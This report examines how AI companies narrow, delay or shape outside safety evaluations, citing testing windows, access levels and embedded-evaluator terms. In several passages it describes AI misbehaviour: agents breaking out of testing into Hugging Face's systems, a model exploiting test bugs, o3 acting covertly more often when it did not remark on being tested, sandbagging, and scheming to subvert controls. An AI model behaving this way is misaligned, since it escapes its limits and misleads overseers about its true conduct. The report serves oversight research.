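# When AI companies and other audited parties resist: narrow access, delay and selective disclosure in evaluations

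## What an outside evaluation needs from the company, and how cooperation fails

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation by a qualified person, who then tells others whether the organisation's statements are accurate or whether it meets a standard. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an accounting firm checks a company's books so that investors do not have to take the company's word for its profits. Government auditors examine ministries in much the same way, and inspectors examine aircraft, food plants and nuclear sites. The organisation being examined, the auditee, holds most of the evidence because it keeps the records, employs the people who know what happened and controls the building. An auditor therefore needs either the auditee's cooperation or a way to get the evidence without it.

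Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have let outsiders test some of those models, often before release. The testers want to know whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or whether it might act against its developer's intentions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. It uses "audit" for a systematic process that can draw on both and gives other people assurance about the result. Testing whether a model can find software vulnerabilities is an evaluation, while checking that a company operates the safeguards it describes, including in its internal use of AI, is closer to an audit. According to the paper, outside assessors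 in December 2025 mostly measured what models could do and seldom examined how companies managed risk.

### The system, information about it, time, and freedom to report

External evaluators are people or organizations outside a company who test its models or review its safety practices. They need the company to give them access to the model, information about it, time, and the freedom to publish what they find. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the first three.

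Companies can give evaluators different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and activations (the intermediate values it computes before answering), and can retrain the model however the evaluator chooses. Grey-box access lies between the two and may include some activations, the right to retrain the model on the evaluator's data, or log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of an answer. The difference matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator with only black-box access needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with log-probabilities can calculate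 how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

The version of the model the evaluator receives also matters. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that catch some of what gets through. An evaluator who gets a refusal therefore learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. So evaluators often ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse. They may also ask for checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at particular points in training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as candidates for the final launch. Testing can start sooner with an early checkpoint, but the model may change substantially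 before release.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third parties and black-box access as typical for academics and civil society. Brundage and colleagues, who looked specifically at the most advanced AI companies, describe narrower access. Most evaluators there had only the access that any customer has, and a select few received early or privileged access.

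Information about the model helps the evaluator interpret what it sees. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into training data, the configuration the company will deploy, internal test results, and safeguards. For each, they describe a range from minimal to comprehensive disclosure. At the minimal end, OpenAI once gave METR, one of the main external evaluators, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an attestation requires little of the company and gives the evaluator nothing to check. At the comprehensive end, full internal reports and transcripts would show whether a low score reflected a real limit of the model or a weak test.

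Time determines how much of this the evaluator can use. Evaluators with little time rely on tests they already have, and can rarely build new ones or rerun those that failed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

A contract usually sets the terms of publication. Brundage and colleagues write that developers typically grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

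### Who the evaluators are, and on what footing they work

A small group of organisations does most of this testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research specialises in tests for deception and hidden goals. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds tools for examining how models behave and why. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, concentrates on biological risks. The group also includes two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

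What any of them can do when a company says no depends on their footing, and auditors in general stand on one of three.

Some outside investigators can legally compel cooperation. When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas without the airline's agreement, and the operator must preserve the wreckage and records.

A listed company chooses and pays the accounting firm that audits it, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Still, the law generally requires a listed company to publish audited accounts, so it can change its auditor but cannot go without one.

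A guest evaluator gets access only with the company's consent, which the company can refuse to give again. It has no legal power to demand access and no client that is required to hire an evaluator. Most AI evaluators have been guests, including the two government institutes, because companies have given them models by agreement. METR accepts no money from AI companies but still depends on them for access and free computing credits. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). "As a result, you have to stay on their good side."

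Outside evaluation depends heavily on the developer's consent, as METR's own record illustrates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, marked as having no company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights, so METR could study the models without asking permission.

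Outside researchers also depended on OpenAI's cooperation after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during internal security testing. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's own investigation of the incident was outside their scope. Platformer described OpenAI's decision to let them in as voluntary. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI contrasted the situation with air crashes in a Guardian article, covered in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). They argued that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at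 OpenAI's discretion and with its consent."

AI audits may become mandatory. California and dozens of countries want to require them, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), though what governments can legally demand of AI companies today is a separate matter.

### Six forms of resistance

An audited party can refuse, narrow or delay access, choose which evidence evaluators see, edit the report or ignore the findings. Any of these can weaken an evaluation, whatever the motive.

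*Refusing* means giving the evaluator no special access. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch corrected a common belief that METR routinely tested models before release. METR had done so for GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. METR's list of reports has a matching gap, from March 2023 to August 2024. This doesn't establish that METR asked for access and a company refused. A company can also withhold access by never inviting an evaluator, with the same result for the public.

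*Narrowing* means admitting the evaluator but restricting what it can examine. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In November the company announced a programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company on its equipment and under agreed terms. The terms gave evaluators less access than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's assessors had to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them but was not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work yet existed, that assessors could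 ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

A company can delay an evaluation by handing over the model so late that little testing is possible before release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Selecting* means showing evidence that favours the auditee and withholding evidence that does not. The terms of a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 left room for this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each participant could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before that approval, so a company that disliked its report could have left,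 and the public would have read only about the companies that stayed. METR does not report that any company did this, but readers would have no way to tell if one had.

A company that *edits the report* usually relies on a redaction right, a contractual right to remove material from what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June 2026 summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) wrote that both sides informally understood the review to cover confidentiality, and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

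*Ignoring the findings* happens after the evaluation, when the company receives the recommendations and does not act on them. For AI this is hard to document, because evaluators seldom publish what became of their advice. METR did so for gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, in a post that covers its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments and how OpenAI followed up. It is the only one of the several dozen posts in METR's *Updates*, which go back to 2023, that METR describes as covering a company's follow-up to its recommendations. Without such a record, an outsider cannot tell whether a company fixed the problem or did nothing.

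Even when a company cooperates fully, its model's behaviour can make an evaluation unreliable. Some models can tell, at least some of the time, that they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. Some also cheat. During METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and METR treated neither figure as a robust measurement. OpenAI had supplied a version without safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning, so this uncertainty did not come from a refusal to share the model. Better access can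 help an evaluator notice when a model is gaming a test.

### Good reasons for limits, and why outsiders cannot easily check them

Companies have real reasons to hold things back, including protecting trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and aspects of its design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Evaluations also create security risks. Someone who has spent weeks finding ways around a model's safety filters has a list of methods that attackers would want. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Some evaluation material is itself dangerous, such as a transcript in which a model discusses specific pathogens.

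An outside evaluation also takes up the company's staff time. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" from its side. AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be a hard engineering problem but saw no reason why ordinary query access would be.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage most of these difficulties by borrowing safeguards from other industries. They suggest document rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and interfaces that let an evaluator study a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers. Evaluators can take precautions too. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and researchers refer to unreleased models by codename. The case for these measures rests largely on their use elsewhere, and some of the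 more ambitious technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. Still, because these options exist, a good reason to limit access doesn't automatically justify the particular limit a company has chosen.

An outsider usually cannot judge whether a company has restricted an evaluation more than it needed to, because the same restriction can serve both an honest purpose and a self-interested one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. If the finding is a security hole, this delay protects users, but it also postpones bad news, perhaps until after a product launch. To decide which purpose dominated, a reader would need to know what the finding was and how long the repair took, which the company has reason to keep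 confidential. The contract might help, but it is normally confidential too.

A company can narrow this gap by showing the evaluator the withheld material and letting the evaluator say publicly whether the omissions matter. Anthropic did part of this in early 2026, when it gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR could then compare the public and unredacted versions, but readers of the public version still had to rely on METR's judgement of the omissions.

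## Narrow access: what evaluators miss when they are shown less

An evaluator with narrow access can sometimes show that a model is dangerous but can seldom show that it is safe. If a prompt produces working instructions for an attack, the evaluator knows that the model can write them. A refusal is much less conclusive, and wider access helps the evaluator find out the reason for it. Wider access also lets the evaluator ask about the company's conduct, which the evaluator cannot learn by prompting the model.

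### From outputs to company records

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access into three levels. Access Level 1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and they suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little risk. Access Level 2 adds grey-box access and fuller information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Access Level 3 gives evaluators white-box access and comprehensive information, for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They match the levels to three standards in the EU code of practice ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative"), though they acknowledge that the code can be read in other ways. They think companies could already offer Level 2 without significant security risk.

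Charnock and colleagues use "black-box" broadly, so even Level 1 gives evaluators much more than a customer gets: early checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the model's written reasoning and a way to switch off the safety filters. Each helps evaluators answer a different question.

An evaluator with no special access can test only the product available to the public. It can find harmful answers and see whether the safeguards stop common tricks, but it cannot find a dangerous ability before the company releases the model. The company's limits on customer requests may also leave the evaluator with too few results for a reliable estimate.

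An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards off can estimate what an attacker could do after defeating them. Running the same tests with the safeguards on then shows how much they achieve. A low score is still ambiguous, because the evaluator may have prompted the model badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and evaluators who can read this text can see that some models remark that they seem to be in a test. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it, as the think tank IAPS points out in *Evaluation Awareness*. But reading it does not show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's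 o3 model. The rate at which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed the remarks about testing, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. An ordinary test would therefore have made o3 look better behaved than it was, and an evaluator who could read the reasoning but not edit it could not have measured by how much.

Some of a model's abilities do not appear under any prompt. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can bring them out, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model could do. That estimate is especially relevant if customers can fine-tune the model too. It is weaker evidence of how the unmodified model would behave in ordinary use.

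A model can also suspect that it is being tested without writing so, and an evaluator then needs access to its internals to detect the suspicion. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, the model wrote that it suspected a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while an analysis of its activations found unwritten suspicion in 6.5 per cent. A newer method that translates internal activity into words gave a figure of 16 per cent. The differences suggest that there is no settled way to count these cases yet, but Apollo Research reasonably concludes that a low rate of written suspicion is weak evidence that the model took the test for real use. Anthropic has also suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion in two of its models, and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to this technique whenever a company uses it in its own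 tests. Apollo would benefit from deeper access in its own work, but the measurements it relies on here came from Anthropic.

Other questions require the company's records. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out what a developer should be able to claim about "scheming", which it defines for this purpose as a model trying to subvert the controls on itself or its successors. One claim is that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, which an outsider with good access to the model can check. Another is that training did not reward subversion, which an outsider can check only with the training data and a history of what the company changed along the way. The outsider also needs logs of the company's own use of its models to confirm that none attempted subversion during that use, and needs to examine the monitoring system to judge whether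 anyone would have noticed an attempt.

Employees can explain what the records mean and what they leave out. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR. But an interview is only one person's account, and an evaluator who cannot see the relevant records will struggle to confirm it.

### Experiments on restricted audits

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much narrow access weakens an audit by running the same audit with different amounts of information. They tested two models, one that predicts whether a person will reoffend and one that predicts healthcare coverage. They chose one of the simplest tasks in the field, estimating how much a model's results differ between demographic groups. Their simulated auditor received aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without those outputs.

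Researchers found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as anonymising data or stripping it down to what seems necessary, could greatly increase the auditor's error when it worked from individual records. A company may instead offer synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. Generating them can remove unusual cases, which more often belong to minorities, and an audit for discrimination depends on those people. Aggregate statistics can stay more accurate under privacy protection, because a little random noise barely changes a total. But an auditor who receives only totals has to trust the company's arithmetic and cannot investigate anything the totals leave out.

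Narrow access also makes an unwelcome finding easier to dismiss. When the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, the company behind it and some academics disputed the method. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes largely to the limited data available to auditors. A company can thus hand over poor data, claim to have cooperated, and later criticise the audit for relying on it.

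*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) examines whether an auditor can make up for missing access by testing more. The researchers varied three resources together: how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a probe it could use to analyse the results. The probe was a small neural network that the researchers trained on examples with known answers.

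For measuring unfairness, more queries helped more than access to internals. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two classes, and used the probe to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them can estimate it without access to internals.

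The trade is more limited in lie detection. Goyal and colleagues used recorded answers from four language models with publicly available weights, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the answer, but not the hidden instructions, to distinguish lies from honest answers. Its score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

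When an auditor has 100 recorded answers and no access to the model's internals, the probe scores about 0.73 on average. Increasing the number of answers to 3,000 raises the score to 0.90. Keeping 100 answers but adding the activations of the single layer closest to the output raises it slightly more, to 0.92. With both the extra answers and that layer, the probe reaches 0.98, and each further layer adds 0.01 or less on average. Results varied by model, and for Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers. A company that objects to full white-box access could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by exposing a small part of the model, at least for detecting lies like these.

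Auditors seldom know in advance what kind of lie to look for, and the probes did much worse on kinds they had not been trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on such lies, the average score with maximum data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure from a harmful request picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

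The third task is the most relevant to resistance because the developer itself was cheating. When the auditor submitted an input, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. With access only to the model's final yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's internals raised the average score to about 0.69. A developer can easily swap one output for another, but it is harder to fake several layers of activity that match the input and lead to the output. More queries helped only when the auditor could see more than the prediction, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 queries per model.

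Charnock and colleagues had argued that different forms of access do not appear to substitute for one another, and gave the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Goyal and colleagues show that substitution is possible for some tasks. A company withholding internals could use their results to bargain, offering more queries instead. But extra queries do not make up for missing internals when the auditor suspects manipulation, which is when it has most reason to ask for more access. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, and Goyal and colleagues caution that the exact trade-offs will not hold for every audit. But they also cite consistent evidence from a language model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that its trainers had deliberately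 hidden, while a team that could only send it prompts did not.

### The Hugging Face incident and the limits of testing the final version

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The break-in happened during development, so a test of the final model would have come too late, however much access evaluators had to that model.

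Apollo draws on other researchers' earlier arguments to explain why this was more than bad timing. Companies use their models internally well before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent and what staff do after an alarm, which even a flawless test of the model would not reveal. As with o3, a model may also behave better in the final test if it recognises it.

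The incident supports the case for looking earlier, but Apollo also makes a larger claim, that meaningful testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee. A company could send outsiders early checkpoints and monitoring records without embedding them, and nobody has shown that an embedded evaluator would have noticed the agents in July before they reached Hugging Face. Apollo was also preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the argument. Still, an embedded evaluator who finds something unexpected can ask to see another log or talk to another colleague, while an outsider may not know that the log exists.

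OpenAI kept access narrow even after the break-in. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three outside researchers it admitted worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. They could study what the agents had done, but could not test explanations for that behavior by rerunning the model under changed conditions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the incident.

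### "Employee-like access" in September and in November

In September 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies called for slowing the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as a first step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic made the pledge first, and announced that month that it would work with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation. Sam Altman followed with a pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The same month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. It suggested starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and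 whether the models are aligned.

OpenAI presented its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors were Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the internals of AI models. The table draws on the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

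| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, with related training data, test results and monitoring records; some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
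| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Its own software for analysing internals |

This is much more than evaluators had at the start of the year. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and OpenAI has now agreed to let Goodfire analyse model internals. But that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought it looked a lot like contract work. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within the one training run. It also has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

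Apollo planned to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains in unusual detail who decides what. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, although the committee will receive the full report.

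These terms match the pledge poorly. Apollo's team works from a list of approved colleagues and without the internal Slack, limits an employee does not usually face. Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. That rule protects readers from rumors, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony most likely to contradict its records. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

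OpenAI's frontier assurance lead, Lama Ahmad, described the programme as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. The company pointed to the lack of standards for such work and told NPR that assessors can seek official statements about things they learn informally. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the programme as meeting a different commitment, made under what he calls the White House Accord. He welcomed the voluntary pilots but insisted that they fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the November terms may turn out to be the first step that both describe.

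Full employee access would not by itself produce good evidence, because a newcomer would still have to work out which of thousands of records matter. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can realistically learn, but argues that outside specialists can build expertise in scheming by studying several companies. That takes time and enough access at each company to find something worth comparing.

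By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much of the agreed assessment OpenAI was allowing. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had set out to examine training, testing and internal use. Evidence from one part of one training run could not show what models had done during internal use, and researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo's agreement allows it to explain publicly which questions it could not answer and why.

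## Short and late testing before release

Even an evaluator with good access learns little about a model in a few days. Most outside testing has taken place after a model was nearly finished and before the company released it. The company usually sets both dates, so it can shorten the evaluation without refusing any of the evaluator's requests.

### Documented windows since 2024

Companies and evaluators only sometimes publish how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods disclosed up to April 2026. It quotes evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's abilities and risks. An AI model did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so readers who need verified figures will need to consult the originals.

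The table's entries up to April 2026 come from that list, and the two September entries come from METR's own summaries. METR (2026) reported having 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and three weeks later METR (2026) reported the same for Claude Opus 5.5. The last column gives each period in weekdays, ignoring public holidays.

| Date | Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Weekdays (approx.) |
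|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | o1-mini | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| Sept 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | Three weeks, or 15 days | 11 to 15 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo | Less than a week | 5 at most |
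| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
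| Sept 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Some of these periods are how long an evaluator could use the model, and others are how long the evaluation took. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before launch but evaluated it for three weeks. For o3, METR reported three weeks and OpenAI's system card reported 15 days. The two figures would agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

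The table leaves out two longer campaigns from 2024. OpenAI let red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, use versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before launch, but it did not disclose how long any individual red-teamer had access. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Many evaluations are missing from the table because nobody disclosed how long they lasted. METR's summaries for Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from June 2026, do not give a testing period. These gaps could bias the sample in either direction, because evaluators have a reason to mention short windows, which explain why their conclusions are tentative, while companies have a reason to mention long ones. The table also excludes models that no outsider tested before release, for which the window was effectively zero. The disclosed cases show that OpenAI and Anthropic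 have both given important evaluators a week or less, but they are not enough to estimate an industry average.

These testing periods are also too few to establish a trend. Some testers told Axios in 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. METR had about a week in early 2025, three weeks that spring and summer, and two weeks in the later cases, which does not fit that pattern. The UK institute's testing time went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. Axios did not name the testers, and their experience may differ from METR's.

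### The 20-day benchmark

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, recommends a usual minimum of 20 business days, which miclchen quotes, for testing. No entry in the table reaches that minimum, and the median is about six weekdays. METR had half the minimum for each of its two September 2026 evaluations, and the UK institute had 15 per cent of it for Opus 4.6.

The comparison is a little unfair to the companies. The entries before August 2025 concern models released before the code was final, and the code recommends 20 days for most evaluations, not all. AEF-1, another standard from 2025, also mentions 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems". An evaluator who knows a model's predecessor well can reasonably work faster. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because it had already examined GPT-5 and saw no change in the newer model's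 design or training relevant to the risks in question.

That shortcut is less convincing when a model does things its predecessors could not. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model it had previously evaluated could solve. Results from older models are a poor guide to such a model, so the evaluator may need the full four weeks or more.

Under the code, testing should also begin well before the final weeks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for signatories to run lighter tests throughout a model's life and to complete a full risk assessment at least before they put the model on the market.

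### Rare behaviour and the number of runs

Short tests are especially weak at finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, where a run is one complete attempt at a test task. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all look clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case needs that number to fall to 0.05, which gives

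*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation works for small *p*, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The same calculation lets the evaluator rule out rates above about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence after *n* clean runs.

Take an evaluator who can complete 200 runs a day, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Days of testing | Runs | If all runs are clean, rules out rates above about |
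|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 15 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.075% |

A model that misbehaves once in 400 runs could therefore go through five days of testing without misbehaving. If customers then gave it a million similar tasks, it would misbehave about 2,500 times.

The daily number of runs matters as much as the number of days. Axios reports that researchers often share a single endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests, with other testers. The company limits how many requests it accepts, so the testers soon reach the cap. If sharing cuts our evaluator from 200 runs a day to 100, five days of testing can rule out only rates above 0.6 per cent, and ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent takes 30 days instead of 15. A company could ease this problem without postponing its launch by giving each evaluator a separate endpoint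 and a higher limit. This would use computing capacity, but only for a few weeks and a handful of testers.

Companies can measure much lower rates themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. An evaluator would need about 35,000 turns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one violation, which would take almost six months at 200 turns a day. OpenAI made its forecast by having the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations and grading the results automatically. A single reply takes little time, so an outsider with a generous limit could also produce 35,000 fairly quickly, but would lack OpenAI's store of real conversations to start from. Tasks in which a model works on software for hours take much longer to repeat.

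The calculation can overstate how much the tests reveal. It assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the evaluator recognises every failure. Repeating the same few prompts adds less information than the formula implies, because the runs are not independent samples of what users will ask. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the tests never create, or only when it does not suspect a test, extra runs will not help and the evaluator has to design a different test.

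### What else an evaluator does with more time

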